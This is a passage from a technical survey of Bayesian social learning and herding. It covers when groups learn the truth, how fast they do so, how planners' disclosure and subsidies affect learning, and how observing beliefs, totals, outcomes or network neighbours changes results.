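In the two-state model, whether a group is sure to learn doesn't depend on its starting odds, as long as both states are possible. Kartik and colleagues conjectured that, similarly, with more than two states and two actions, if excludability failed, wrong herds could form from every starting belief that gave each state some chance. Chen disproved the conjecture in November 2026.

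The counterexample has the same payoffs as the case with buying and staying out, but a different signal. Measuring all odds against fair value, a negative reading of size s multiplies the odds of undervaluation by s and leaves the odds of overvaluation unchanged. A positive reading multiplies the odds of overvaluation instead. If both extremes are at least as likely as fair value, no reading can make staying out attractive, so the investors are in a cascade.

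Suppose first that the probabilities of undervalued, fairly valued and overvalued are 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14. The odds of each extreme relative to fair value start at 0.375, and each purchase moves both odds halfway to 1, to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.92. The public belief approaches the edge of the cascade region. If the share is fairly valued, there is about an 8% chance that every investor buys it.

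Now let the probabilities be 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14. The odds relative to fair value are 0.57 for undervaluation and 0.43 for overvaluation. One purchase raises them to 0.86 and 0.64, and a second to 1.02 and 0.72. From then on, an investor stays out only after a slightly negative reading, which is equally probable whether the share is fairly valued or overvalued. Further purchases therefore leave the odds of overvaluation at 0.72, below the 1 needed for a cascade, while the odds of undervaluation grow without limit. If purchases continue, the public belief approaches certainty that the share is undervalued. A rational group can't become certain of something false, so if the share is not undervalued, somebody must eventually stay out.

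Chen proves that the group learns from almost every starting belief outside the cascade region. The exceptions are beliefs that balance the two extremes exactly and beliefs from which some finite series of choices leads to such a balance. To learn whether to buy, the group must learn which extreme is true, even though the right action is the same for both. If it ruled out fair value without telling the extremes apart, both would become far more likely than fair value, and the group would already have entered the cascade region.

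The result depends on the details of the signal. Chen finds that one slight change to the counterexample makes wrong herds possible from every starting belief, while the opposite change does not affect the result. With normal signals and the same two actions, wrong herds are also possible from every starting belief that gives all three states some chance. For example, if the investors start at 50% undervalued, 40% fairly valued and 10% overvalued, repeated purchases lead towards certainty that the share is undervalued, without a cascade. But if five investors stay out and the next two buy, the probabilities become 35%, 36% and 29%, and everyone buys from then on. The general question of which starting beliefs lead to learning when only the pairwise condition holds remains open.

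Where starting beliefs affect whether a group learns, public information can guarantee learning as well as break a cascade. In Chen's counterexample, a report that makes one of the extremes less likely than fair value can turn a group that risks a permanent wrong herd into one that is sure to learn. In the two-state model, no report that leaves both states possible can guarantee learning in this way.

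## How long correct learning takes

A group that is certain to learn can still take a very long time. With two states and unbounded private beliefs, only finitely many farmers choose wrongly, but the number may be large, and the average number may be infinite.

Theorists measure the delay in several ways, and the results can differ widely. If only the 51st farmer in a sequence chooses wrongly, the first correct action comes at once and the last mistake comes 51 farmers in, but there is only one mistake. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, call learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong actions over the whole sequence is finite. Tracking how fast the public belief approaches certainty also helps, because this speed largely determines the other measures.

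### Shared signals and visible actions

Suppose farmers use the earlier soil test, whose readings average +1 for good seed and −1 for bad. If they published their readings, each one would on average add 2 to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A farmer relying on ten published readings would choose wrongly 0.08% of the time, and one relying on 25 would do so about three times in ten million. When people share informative signals of any kind, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of signals.

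Learning is always slower when farmers see only one another's choices than when they also see the evidence behind them. *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) proves that, whatever the signals, the logarithm of the public odds grows less than in proportion to the number of farmers. Once the public belief strongly favours the seed, each further adoption raises the log odds by roughly the probability that the farmer would have rejected a bad seed. That probability shrinks as the public belief strengthens, because a farmer then needs stronger evidence to reject. The size of the slowdown depends on the signals, and with suitable signals the growth can be arbitrarily close to proportional.

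Learning slows drastically when signals are normal, because the log odds grow only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of farmers. With the soil test, a thousand adoptions in a row bring the public odds to about 4,700 to 1, roughly what four published readings would typically give. A million adoptions bring them to about 140,000 to 1, roughly what six readings would give.

Mistakes can also come very late. If the seed is good, every farmer may adopt it until one far down the line gets an extremely misleading reading and rejects it. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that with normal signals, the probability that the nth farmer is the first to make a mistake falls more slowly than 1/n^(1+ε) for any positive ε. This is slow enough that the expected date of the first mistake, which is the sum of each date times its probability, is infinite. The expected date of the last mistake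 is therefore infinite too.

Sørensen conjectured in 1996 that the expected date of the last mistake is infinite for every kind of signal. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues disproved this with signal distributions in which very strong signals are unusually common. In one of them, evidence for the truth with a likelihood ratio above a million occurs half as often as evidence with a ratio above a thousand. Their proof starts from the fact that the crowd rarely changes its mind many times, because each time it switches to the correct action, there is at least some fixed chance that it never switches back. A long delay therefore requires a long run of identical actions that somebody eventually breaks, and such runs are very unlikely when strong evidence is this common.

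### A wait that always ends but has an infinite average

In the unbounded case worked out earlier, each adoption adds 2 to the public odds. Suppose the seed is bad and the odds start even. The first farmer wrongly adopts with probability 25%. If the first adopts, the second adopts with probability 56%, and if both adopt, the third adopts with probability 69%. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the first n farmers all choose wrongly with probability close to 1/(3.14n), which is about 3% for ten farmers and 0.3% for a hundred.

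Some farmer eventually rejects the seed, but the expected number who adopt it before then is infinite. That number is the sum, over all n, of the chance that the first n farmers all adopt, and this chance shrinks only like 1/n. If farmers could see one another's signals, the hundredth would be wrong less than once in ten billion times.

The expected number of farmers who choose wrongly before anyone chooses correctly can be infinite in an endless sequence and still be small in any group of realistic size. The table shows this number for sequences that stop after a given number of farmers.

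| Farmers in the sequence | Each adoption adds 2 to the odds | Normal soil test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 million | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 6.7 | about 700 |

The soil test does better among a thousand farmers and much worse among a billion. Its average number of mistakes comes mostly from rare cases in which very many farmers choose wrongly. In a sequence of a million farmers, the chance that all of them choose wrongly is about one in 180,000, and this possibility alone accounts for more than half of the ten expected mistakes.

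### How common strong evidence must be

Let F(x) be the probability, before anyone knows the state, that a farmer's private belief in the seed is at most x. Rosenberg and Vieille found that if signals are equally informative in both directions, learning is efficient if and only if the integral of 1/F(x) from 0 to 1 is finite. On average, it takes 1/F(x) farmers to find one with a private belief of x or lower, so the integral adds up the waiting times for contrary evidence of every strength.

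A rough derivation shows why the waiting times enter this way. Suppose everyone so far has adopted, and let u be the public probability that the seed is bad.

1. The next farmer rejects only if their private belief in the seed is below u. If the seed is bad, this has a probability of about 2F(u) when u is small.
2. An adoption therefore lowers u by a fraction of about 2F(u), so lowering u by a small amount du takes about du/(2uF(u)) farmers.
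3. Because the public belief is well calibrated, the chance that a wrong run lasts until the public probability has fallen to u is roughly proportional to u.
4. Multiplying the number of farmers by this chance cancels the u. The expected length of the wrong run is then proportional to the integral of 1/F(u).

This covers only the first run, but later runs behave similarly. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, explain that the expected number of wrong runs is finite, so the total number of mistakes depends on how long those runs last. The public belief is never extreme when a new run begins, because the dissenter who starts it moves the belief back past even odds.

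The criterion is easiest to apply when F(x) behaves like x^α near zero. The number α, called the tail exponent, measures how quickly strong evidence becomes rare. Learning is efficient when α is below 1, because the integral of 1/x^α near zero is then finite, and inefficient otherwise.

| Tail exponent | Evidence 100 times stronger is | Odds after n adoptions in a row grow like | Chance that the first n are all wrong falls like | Expected mistakes |
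|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 times rarer | n² | 1/n² | Finite |
| 1 | 100 times rarer | n | 1/n | Infinite |
| 2 | 10,000 times rarer | √n | 1/√n | Infinite |

When each adoption adds 2 to the odds, the exponent is exactly 1. This case narrowly fails the criterion, which is why its expected number of mistakes grows slowly with the size of the group. Normal signals with different averages fail by more, because their F falls faster than any power of x.

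Learning from normal signals can be faster if the states differ in variance. Rosenberg and Vieille analyze the case of equal means and different variances in the *Supplement to "On the Efficiency of Social Learning"* (2019). Suppose good and bad seed have the same average yield, but the yield of bad seed varies more, and each farmer sees the yield of one trial plot. Extreme yields are then evidence of bad seed, and the evidence can be arbitrarily strong. If the seed is bad, the expected wait until a farmer first rejects it is finite if and only if its yield variance is more than twice that of good seed.

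A finite average doesn't guarantee a single deadline for a whole class of signals. *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning* (Kavaler 2019) gives a stricter condition that guarantees one. After an unbroken run of correct actions, the probability that the nth farmer conforms must differ between the two states by more than ψ/n^ν, where ψ and ν are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. Then, for any chosen level of confidence, there is a date after which nobody errs, and that date depends only on the confidence level, ψ and ν. Signals with a positive tail exponent fail this condition even when learning is efficient, because the difference shrinks like 1/n, faster than ψ/n^ν.

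### Seeing less of the past

Rosenberg and Vieille also show that, under mild conditions, learning is efficient when farmers see every earlier choice if and only if it is efficient when they see only the latest one. With a tail exponent of 1, the expected number of mistakes is infinite in both cases, but the expected wait for the first correct action differs. A farmer who sees only the previous choice is about half as sure of the crowd as one who sees a long unbroken run, and breaks a wrong run about twice as often. Rosenberg and Vieille prove that this is enough to make the expected wait finite. Farmers also break correct runs more often, so mistakes keep occurring.

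People learn much more slowly when each sees one earlier choice picked at random than when each sees the latest choice. *Lower Bounds on the Rate of Learning in Social Networks*, by Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues, compares the two arrangements for the same signals. If everyone sees the latest choice, the nth person's chance of error falls like 1/n, and the hundredth farmer is wrong about 1% of the time. If everyone sees a random earlier choice, it falls only like 1/log n. The hundredth farmer is wrong about 10% of the time and the millionth about 5%, because people keep seeing old choices, which don't reflect the evidence gathered since.

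### Whether a planner can speed up learning

Farmers choose what is best for themselves and ignore how much their choices could teach others. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, ask whether a well-meaning planner could correct for this. The planner sees every choice but none of the signals. It can decide what each farmer learns about earlier choices, and it can offer a subsidy to those who adopt or to those who reject. The farmers know how the planner operates and respond rationally.

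Hiding an early choice can make a wrong herd less likely. Suppose each farmer's signal is right two times in three, apart from a tiny chance that it is conclusive proof. If every farmer sees all earlier choices, they all copy the first farmer until somebody finds proof that the first was wrong, so the herd starts out wrong a third of the time. If the planner hides the first choice from the second farmer, later farmers can draw on two independent choices, and the chance of a wrong herd falls to about 26%.

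But Brandl and colleagues prove that when the tail exponent is 1 or more, no disclosure policy makes learning efficient, even when combined with subsidies, as long as the expected total of the subsidies offered is finite. For these signals, this settles a question that Rosenberg and Vieille left open. Brandl and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for thinner tails, which would include normal signals.

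The obstacle to efficient learning is that farmers follow their own interests. If the planner gives them accurate information, they rely on it and their choices reveal little, while withholding it makes their choices more revealing but more often wrong. The farmers have enough evidence between them, since learning would be efficient if they shared their signals. Choices between two actions can also reveal enough, because learning could be efficient for any tail exponent if the planner could order farmers to reject on weaker evidence than they would on their own. People who slightly underrate one another's evidence would behave in much the same way without being ordered to.

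The proof compares how much the planner learns from a farmer with how likely the farmer is to be wrong. When each adoption adds 2 to the odds, an adoption at odds of 200 to 1 raises them by 1%, while the chance that the crowd is wrong is about 0.5%. At 2,000 to 1, the figures are 0.1% and 0.05%. The expected movement in the log odds stays at about twice the chance that the crowd is wrong. A farmer who also uses their own signal is still wrong at least a quarter as often as the crowd, because when the crowd is wrong, the farmer's signal agrees with it at least a quarter of the time.

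If the expected number of mistakes were finite, the expected total movement in the log odds would therefore be finite too. The planner could then never approach certainty, and farmers who each have at most one signal that the planner lacks would keep making mistakes. This contradicts the initial assumption. When the tail exponent is below 1, an adoption moves the odds by much more than the chance of error, so the argument doesn't apply.

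Subsidies for going against the crowd can overcome this, but only if they are nearly as large as the gain from choosing correctly. Suppose a correct choice is worth 1 and the planner offers 0.9 for rejecting the seed. Farmers then adopt only if they are at least 95% sure that the seed is good. At public odds of 200 to 1, contrary evidence of about 10.5 to 1 is enough to make a farmer reject, whereas without the subsidy it would have to exceed 200 to 1. Adoption despite the subsidy is therefore stronger evidence that the seed is good, and raises the public odds to 238 to 1 instead of 202 to 1. The planner has only about a 1 in 120 chance of having to pay.

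A subsidy of 0.9 reduces the evidence a farmer needs by a factor of 19, however high the odds are. Any fixed subsidy below 1 likewise reduces it by a constant factor, which can't make up for a thin tail as the odds keep growing. The planner must therefore offer infinitely many farmers subsidies that come arbitrarily close to 1, so the total on offer is infinite.

The planner can still make actual spending as small as it likes, even if farmers see the whole history. When the tail exponent is 1, the planner can set the subsidies so that the chance of paying the nth farmer falls like 1/n^(4/3), while the amount that farmer's choice adds to the log odds falls like 1/n^(2/3). Learning is efficient because the additions to the log odds have an infinite sum, and the cost is finite because the chances of paying have a finite sum. The planner can reduce the cost further without losing efficiency by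 offering subsidies only at more extreme beliefs. Farmers must still believe that the planner would pay every dissenter nearly the full value of a correct choice, however many there were.

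## What is observed: stated beliefs, totals or outcomes

In the basic model, farmers see what earlier farmers chose and in what order. People often see more, as when a colleague says how confident they are, or less, as when they see only a sales figure or a neighbour's harvest. With the same private evidence, a group can learn the truth from one kind of observation but not from another.

### Stated beliefs

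In the worked case with signals of accuracy 0.7, learning stops after two adoptions. Suppose each farmer instead announces the exact probability that the seed is good. If the first farmer says 70%, the first signal was "good". If the second says 84%, the second signal was "good" too, since a "bad" one would have brought the probability back to 50%. The third farmer will say 93% after a "good" signal and 70% after a "bad" one.

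Suppose the third farmer says 70%. The odds have gone from 49/9 to 7/3, so the new signal multiplied them by 3/7, which is the likelihood ratio of a "bad" signal. The third farmer still plants the seed, but everyone now knows that two signals were good and one was bad. Later farmers can work out the signal behind every report in this way, so the group learns as much as if its members had published their signals. Even very weak signals are enough. If each signal is right 51% of the time, the group will be right 98% of the time after about 10,500 signals.

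The decoding works only if listeners understand that each report already includes the earlier ones. Someone who treated the three reports as independent evidence would count the first farmer's signal three times.

Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, studied a decision in which people have reason to reveal their exact beliefs. Each agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the seed is good and 0 if it is bad. For an agent who believes the seed is good with probability μ, the expected loss is

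μ(1 − a)² + (1 − μ)a² = (a − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

This is smallest when a equals μ, so the agent's action is the agent's belief.

Ali (2018), in *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds*, calls a decision responsive if any change in an agent's belief changes the best action. Ali proved that, with two states, agents facing a responsive decision always learn asymptotically, however weak their signals are. If the action that is best under certainty is also best when an agent is nearly certain, agents learn if and only if private beliefs are unbounded. This second case includes every choice from a finite list, such as whether to adopt or reject.

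### Why a continuous range of options is not always enough

Agents do not always reveal their beliefs when they can choose from a continuous range. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Information*, Ali (2016) gives an example in which investors decide what share of their wealth to put into a risky asset. Each unit invested returns 2 if the asset is good and nothing if it is bad, and investors maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. An investor who thinks the asset is good with probability μ therefore invests a share of 2μ − 1, or nothing if μ is below one half, so observers cannot tell beliefs below one half apart.

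With signals of accuracy 0.7 and even starting odds, the first investor puts in 40% after a "good" signal and nothing after a "bad" one. If the first puts in nothing, a second investor with a "good" signal thinks the asset is 50% likely to be good and also puts in nothing, and nobody invests after that. Investment stops for good as soon as "bad" signals outnumber "good" ones, which has a probability of 3/7, or 43%, if the asset is good. The investors never settle on a bad asset, because small investments keep revealing their signals as long as anyone is investing.

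*Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces* (Huck and Oechssler, 1997) gives another counterexample. Agents choose any point on a circle, and their loss is the squared distance from that point to an unknown target. Each signal indicates which of two arcs contains the target. The best choice is always the midpoint of one of the arcs, so agents use only two points and a cascade is certain. When the arcs are almost equal and signals are right 57% of the time, the group settles on the correct arc only about 60% of the time. With three arcs and three signals, agents would choose points between the midpoints, which would reveal what they know.

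### Rounded reports

People usually round the probabilities they state, saying 80% or "likely" rather than 84%. Under Lee's squared loss, the best permitted report is the one nearest to the agent's belief. Once the public belief is strong enough, that report is the same whichever signal the agent receives.

Suppose farmers' signals have accuracy 0.7 and farmers round their stated beliefs to the nearest 10%. Once "good" signals outnumber "bad" ones by five, the next farmer is at least 96.7% confident whichever signal they get, and so reports 100%, and from then on the reports reveal nothing more about the signals. The table applies the same reasoning to other scales, with the same signal accuracy.

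| Permitted reports | When reports stop revealing signals | Chance of settling on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | One report leads by 2 | 25% |
| 0%, 50% or 100% | At once | Everyone says 50% forever |
| Steps of 25% | One signal leads by 4 | 3.3% |
| Steps of 10% | One signal leads by 5 | 1.4% |
| Steps of 1% | One signal leads by 8 | 0.1% |

A finer scale usually helps. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, notes that as the set of actions gets richer, cascades take longer to form on average and contain more information. But the three-point scale does worse than a choice between yes and no. A farmer with one "good" signal is 70% confident, which is closer to 50% than to 100%. The first farmer therefore says 50% with either signal, which reveals nothing about the signal, so everyone after says 50% too. An option to say "don't know" can therefore prevent a group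 from learning anything if each member's evidence is weak.

### Noisy observation

Exact reports are much less useful if others observe them with even small errors. Vives analyses a model in which agents estimate an unknown number, such as the average yield of a new seed. Each agent has a private signal with a normally distributed error and states a best estimate, which later agents observe with random error.

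Let τ be the precision of the public information, which is one divided by its variance, and let a private signal and the listeners' error each have a precision of 1. An agent's estimate gives a weight of 1/(1 + τ) to the private signal and the rest to the public information. As τ grows, the signal moves the estimate less but the listeners' error stays the same size, so when τ is large, a new estimate adds only about 1/τ² to the public precision. It therefore takes about τ² estimates to raise the precision by 1, and about τ³/3 to reach τ from the start. After t estimates, the precision is roughly the cube root of 3t.

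Without noise, a thousand estimates are as informative as a thousand signals, but with noise they are only as informative as about 13. Vives calculates that agents need about 1,000 rounds with noise to reach the precision they would reach in 10 rounds without it. With noise, the typical error shrinks like one over the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times without noise. *How Fast do Rational Agents Learn?* (Vives, 1993) had found the same rate for traders learning from market prices.

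Agents still reach the truth eventually, because if the precision of public information stopped growing, they would keep giving their own signals some fixed weight and listeners would keep learning from them. Less noise helps by a constant factor but doesn't change the cube-root rate. But learning proceeds at the normal rate if a fixed share of agents in every round already know the answer, since they ignore what others say and their statements remain equally informative.

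### Totals without order

Observers who see only an average of past actions can do even worse. Larson (2011) showed that they can't correct for the influence of early actions on later ones, so early errors persist. They learn as fast as if they had pooled their signals if old actions fade from the average quickly enough, but otherwise public precision may grow only like the logarithm of the number of agents.

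When people choose between two options and observers see only how many chose each, the less popular option can be the better one. Callander and Hörner (2009), in *The wisdom of the minority*, found that it can be rational to abandon one's own information and follow the minority. This happens only if people differ enough in how well informed they are and not too many are well informed.

Suppose, for example, that diners are choosing between two restaurants. One diner in five is a local who knows which is better, and the rest are tourists who know nothing about either. Nobody can tell locals from tourists. Diners arrive one at a time and see how many people are in each restaurant. A tourist who finds both empty picks at random, and later tourists choose whichever restaurant is more likely to be better, given those numbers.

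If the first diner picks the better restaurant, the second and third go there too, because tourists follow and locals know it is better. So a two-to-one split happens only if the first diner is a tourist who picks the worse restaurant, which has a probability of 40%. The split can then happen in three ways.

| Second diner | Third diner | Probability | Better restaurant has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist, follows the first | Local, goes to the better one | 6.4% | One diner |
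| Local, goes to the better one | Tourist, guesses wrong | 3.2% | One diner |
| Local, goes to the better one | Local, or tourist who guesses right | 4.8% | Two diners |

The restaurant with one diner is better in 9.6 of these 14.4 percentage points, or two-thirds of the time, so a tourist who sees the split should join the lone diner. In this example, the minority is more likely to be right whenever locals make up less than half of the diners. A tourist never leaves a unanimous crowd, so the first person to do so must be a local, whereas the crowd may be a tourist who guessed and someone who copied the guess.

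If diners could see the order of arrivals, they would know who first chose a different restaurant from the diners before them, and they would all follow that person. When diners see only totals, a tourist who sees one diner in each restaurant has to guess which to choose, even though one of those diners is certainly a local.

### When only one choice leaves a trace

A doctor may know how many colleagues have prescribed a new drug, but not how many considered it and decided against it. *Aggregate information cascades* (Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, 2011) models agents who see only the number of earlier investments. They don't know their place in the sequence, so an agent who sees no investments might be first or might come after many others who declined.

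Guarino and colleagues proved that cascades then occur only on the visible action, investing. Suppose that everyone who saw no investments declined regardless of their signal. Nobody would ever invest, so seeing no investments would be equally likely whether the project was good or bad. An agent with a "good" signal should therefore follow it, which contradicts the supposition.

Seeing no investments is also limited evidence. With three agents and signals of accuracy 0.7, an agent sees no investments if they are first, or if everyone before them had a "bad" signal. If the project is good, the chances of seeing no investments from the three positions are 1, 0.3 and 0.09, which add up to 1.39. If it is bad, they are 1, 0.7 and 0.49, which add up to 2.19. The odds that the project is good therefore fall to 1.39/2.19, or 0.63, and a "good" signal raises them to 1.48, so the agent should invest.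 In larger groups the odds fall further but stay above 3/7, the point at which they would cancel a "good" signal.

Cascades of investment do occur. *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, a laboratory study by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, gives the thresholds for the same signals. An agent with a "bad" signal should invest after seeing 2 investments in a group of 3, 4 in a group of 10, and 7 in a group of 19. Four investments are enough in a group of ten, even though they are a minority, because the agent doesn't know how many people have had the chance to invest.

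The theory predicts investment in almost 60% of decisions in the larger groups, but the study's participants invested in no more than 40%. In the groups of 10 and 19, participants who saw no investments usually chose not to invest. Participants also ignored "bad" signals less often than they should have once investments reached the threshold. Cavatorta and colleagues conclude that people treat an absence of investments as worse news than it is. A good option can therefore fail to spread because nobody has been seen to choose it, even though this would not happen among rational agents.

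### Random samples and unknown positions

People may also see only a few earlier decisions, picked at random. Vives reports that Smith and Sørensen found that agents still learn in this case, and when they see totals, if private signals can be arbitrarily strong. The proof is harder because the belief based on observation is no longer a martingale. Two successive agents may draw different samples, so the later one doesn't simply add a new observation to what the earlier one knew. An agent with an unusual sample should expect the next agent to draw a more ordinary one and hold a less extreme belief.

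Banerjee and Fudenberg, whose 2004 work Vives also describes, found that people can settle on the better option from very small samples. Seeing two others is enough if everyone is equally likely to be sampled and signals are informative enough. If those two disagree, they roughly cancel each other out and the agent relies on private evidence, which keeps new information flowing into the population.

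In *Observational learning with position uncertainty* (Monzón and Rapp, 2014), agents sample earlier decisions without knowing their own place in the sequence, so they can't tell whether a sampled decision came from an early, poorly informed predecessor or from someone with a long history to draw on. Provided the sampling rule stays the same over time, agents learn asymptotically if private beliefs are unbounded. If private beliefs are bounded, agents eventually do at least as well as someone who acts alone on the strongest possible signal, the same lower limit as when everyone sees the whole history. In a simple case from the paper, not knowing one's position slows learning only modestly.

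### When imitation makes a crowd more informative

In the basic model, people who copy a crowd add nothing to what others can learn from it. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) presents a setting in which copying makes the crowd more informative. Each agent sees only how many of the last few people adopted a risky product. Agents with low costs adopt regardless of whether the product is good, while agents with high costs should adopt only if it is. A few agents of each kind know whether the product is good.

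Suppose half of the agents have high costs, each agent has a 20% chance of knowing the truth, and each sees the last five choices. If uninformed agents with high costs never adopt, the last five people have all adopted 7.8% of the time when the product is good and 3.1% of the time when it is bad, a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

Now suppose these agents adopt whenever they see such a run. If the product is good, nobody has a reason to break the run, so eventually every agent sees one. If the product is bad, each agent has a 10% chance of being an informed person with high costs, who will break the run, so agents see a run of five only 14% of the time. The likelihood ratio rises to 7.2, because a run of five is now probably the end of a much longer run that informed agents have had many chances to break.

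Each agent therefore has more reason to copy if others do. If an agent with high costs needs a likelihood ratio of 5 to adopt, the population can be stable either with everyone copying runs of five or with nobody doing so. Antić and Pei prove that no agent is worse off when everyone copies than when nobody does.

The result has limits. If agents see only one predecessor, copying doesn't change how informative that person's choice is. If agents can't adopt a product until they have seen someone else use it or have learned its quality themselves, copying can make runs less informative when most agents have low costs and few are informed. And because agents see only the last few choices, they never accumulate enough evidence to be certain, though they can when everyone sees the full history.

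### Seeing results without choices

A farmer may see how well a neighbour's crop did without knowing how the neighbour planted it. A poor harvest could mean that the usual method doesn't suit the soil, or that the neighbour used another method. In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) study agents who see all earlier results in order but none of the choices behind them. Danenberg and Wolitzky assume that anyone who also knew the choices could eventually work out the state. Agents who see only the results may still fail to learn it, and they are more likely to fail when their private signals are precise.

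Suppose a valley's soil is either clay or sand, and there is a planting technique for each. A crop succeeds with probability 75% if the technique suits the soil and 25% if it doesn't. When public information makes clay and sand equally likely, farmers follow their private signals. If the signals are equally reliable in both soils, farmers choose the right technique equally often in both, so the same proportion of crops succeeds. Later farmers can't learn anything about the soil from the harvests, however many they see. Danenberg and Wolitzky call this match confounding because either technique is more likely to succeed when it matches the soil.

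Whether farmers get stuck at even odds depends on what happens when the public belief moves away from 50%. Danenberg and Wolitzky give an example in which signal strength varies. Suppose the public belief in clay has reached 60%.

| Range of private beliefs | Crops that succeed if the soil is clay | Crops that succeed if it is sand |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 75% | 25% |
| 0% to 100% | 67% | 57% |

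When signals are weak, every farmer uses the clay technique. Everyone knows this, so the harvests are a clear test of whether the soil is clay. When signals are strong, many farmers follow their own evidence even when it contradicts the public belief. A good harvest might then come from the clay technique on clay or the sand technique on sand, so people learn little about the soil from it.

With the strong signals, a success near even odds multiplies the logarithm of the public odds by about 1.4, and a failure multiplies it by about one third. Although 62.5% of crops succeed, failures have the larger effect, so the belief tends to drift back to even odds. With the weak signals, a success multiplies the logarithm by about 3.4, and a failure reverses its sign and makes it 1.6 times as large, which moves the belief to the other side of even odds. Both results leave the belief farther from even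 odds, so it can't settle there.

The threshold is a range of private beliefs from about 30% to 70%. If the range is narrower, farmers learn the right technique from almost every starting belief. If it is even slightly wider, they may get stuck when they start from some beliefs near even odds, and farmers who get stuck are right only about 60% of the time. This rises to 75% as signals get stronger, but only because farmers can rely more on their own evidence.

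In the strong-signal case, farmers' private beliefs are unbounded, which would guarantee learning if farmers saw one another's choices. But when they see only harvests, strong signals make those choices harder to guess.

### Results that hide the state

Vaccination can produce a different kind of confusion. Suppose parents should vaccinate only if a disease is highly infectious, but don't know whether it is. They see how many children fall ill but not how many are vaccinated. Danenberg and Wolitzky give an example with these chances of illness:

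| | Less infectious disease | Highly infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated child | 10% | 20% |
| Unvaccinated child | 80% | 90% |

If 43% of parents vaccinate against the less infectious disease and 57% against the highly infectious one, half of all children fall ill in both cases, because the extra vaccination exactly offsets the extra infectiousness. Danenberg and Wolitzky call this oppositional confounding. It can occur when the action and the state affect the result in opposite directions and the action has the larger effect.

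For the two illness rates to be equal, vaccination must be about 14 percentage points more common when the disease is highly infectious. Only fairly informative private signals can create such a gap. In the example, if private beliefs stay between about 36% and 64%, the gap is always smaller, so more children fall ill when the disease is highly infectious, and parents learn the truth from any starting belief. With a wider range, there are two public beliefs at which the illness rates are equal, and parents can get stuck at either.

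Danenberg and Wolitzky prove that, with two states, two actions and two possible results, learning can fail only through match and oppositional confounding. Under mild technical conditions, agents learn for almost every starting belief if signals are weak enough, but may fail to learn for a range of starting beliefs if signals are precise enough.

The restriction to two results matters because if harvests can be poor, fair or good, learning stops only if each result is as frequent in one state as in the other, which would take a coincidence. More detailed results don't help, however, if the detail is unrelated to the state and the action. Parents may see a range of measles symptoms, but if the disease's infectiousness and the vaccine affect only whether a child catches measles, parents learn no more from the symptoms than from whether the child caught it.

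The effect of precise signals also depends on whether people see results in order. In an earlier model by Wolitzky, a large population acts in each period and agents see unordered samples of past results. Weak private signals prevent learning in this model, and strong ones make it possible. In the vaccine example, parents with almost no private evidence all do much the same thing, so illness is more common if the disease is highly infectious than if it isn't. Once parents have learned the truth, illness must be less common in the highly infectious case, at 20% compared with 80%. To get there, the population would have to pass through a point at which the two rates are equal, where parents learn nothing from the samples. If private signals are strong enough, illness is less common in the highly infectious case from the start, so the population never has to pass through that point. Parents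 who see the whole ordered history don't have this problem, because they can work out what earlier parents knew and therefore what they probably did.

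## Whom each person observes: networks and expanding observations

In most of the models so far, all farmers see the same record. Real farmers watch their own neighbours, and two farmers may watch entirely different people. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) works out when a group still learns if its members observe different people. Its model is the basic one, except that agent n sees only the choices of certain predecessors, called n's neighbourhood, which may be fixed or random.

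Each agent knows its own neighbourhood, the set of agents it observes. It also knows the probability distribution of every other agent's neighbourhood, but not the neighbourhood itself. Neighbourhoods are independent, so an agent's own neighbourhood gives no information about anyone else's.

### Expanding observations

A network has expanding observations if, for every fixed number K, the probability that agent n sees nobody later than agent K tends to zero as n grows. An agent who sees nobody at all counts as seeing nobody later than K. Late farmers may still watch some of the first thousand, but the probability that a farmer also watches someone after the first thousand must approach one for farmers later and later in the sequence. The same must hold for the first million.

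Expanding observations is a mild condition. It holds if everyone sees all earlier choices, only the latest one, or one picked at random. It still holds if odd-numbered farmers watch only odd-numbered farmers and even-numbered farmers watch only even-numbered ones. It fails if everyone watches only the first ten farmers.

The expanding observations condition can fail even when farmers see several people on average. Suppose each farmer sees each predecessor independently, with the same small probability, chosen so that every farmer sees three people on average. About 5% of farmers then see nobody, however late they come, so the condition fails. It holds if each farmer sees exactly one predecessor, chosen at random. Acemoglu and colleagues consider networks in which agent n sees each predecessor with probability A/(n − 1)^C, where A and C are positive constants. The average number seen grows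 without limit if C is below 1. With unbounded private beliefs, agents learn in that case and fail to learn if C is 1 or more.

### A group that everyone watches forever

Without expanding observations, some finite group is the only source for infinitely many agents, or at least has a fixed chance of being their only source. Acemoglu and colleagues call such a group excessively influential and prove that it always prevents asymptotic learning.

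In the earlier unbounded example, a farmer's private belief q has density 2q if the seed is good and 2(1 − q) if it is bad, and the first farmer is right 75% of the time. If every later farmer sees only the first farmer's choice, each is right with probability 15/16 when the first was right and 7/16 when the first was wrong, or about 81% overall. This probability is the same for every later farmer, so accuracy does not improve further as more farmers choose.

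A larger group raises this figure but can't bring it to 100%. A farmer who sees only members of a group of K people can draw on at most K + 1 signals, counting their own. No signal in the model is conclusive, so any finite number of them leaves some chance of error, even when private beliefs are unbounded.

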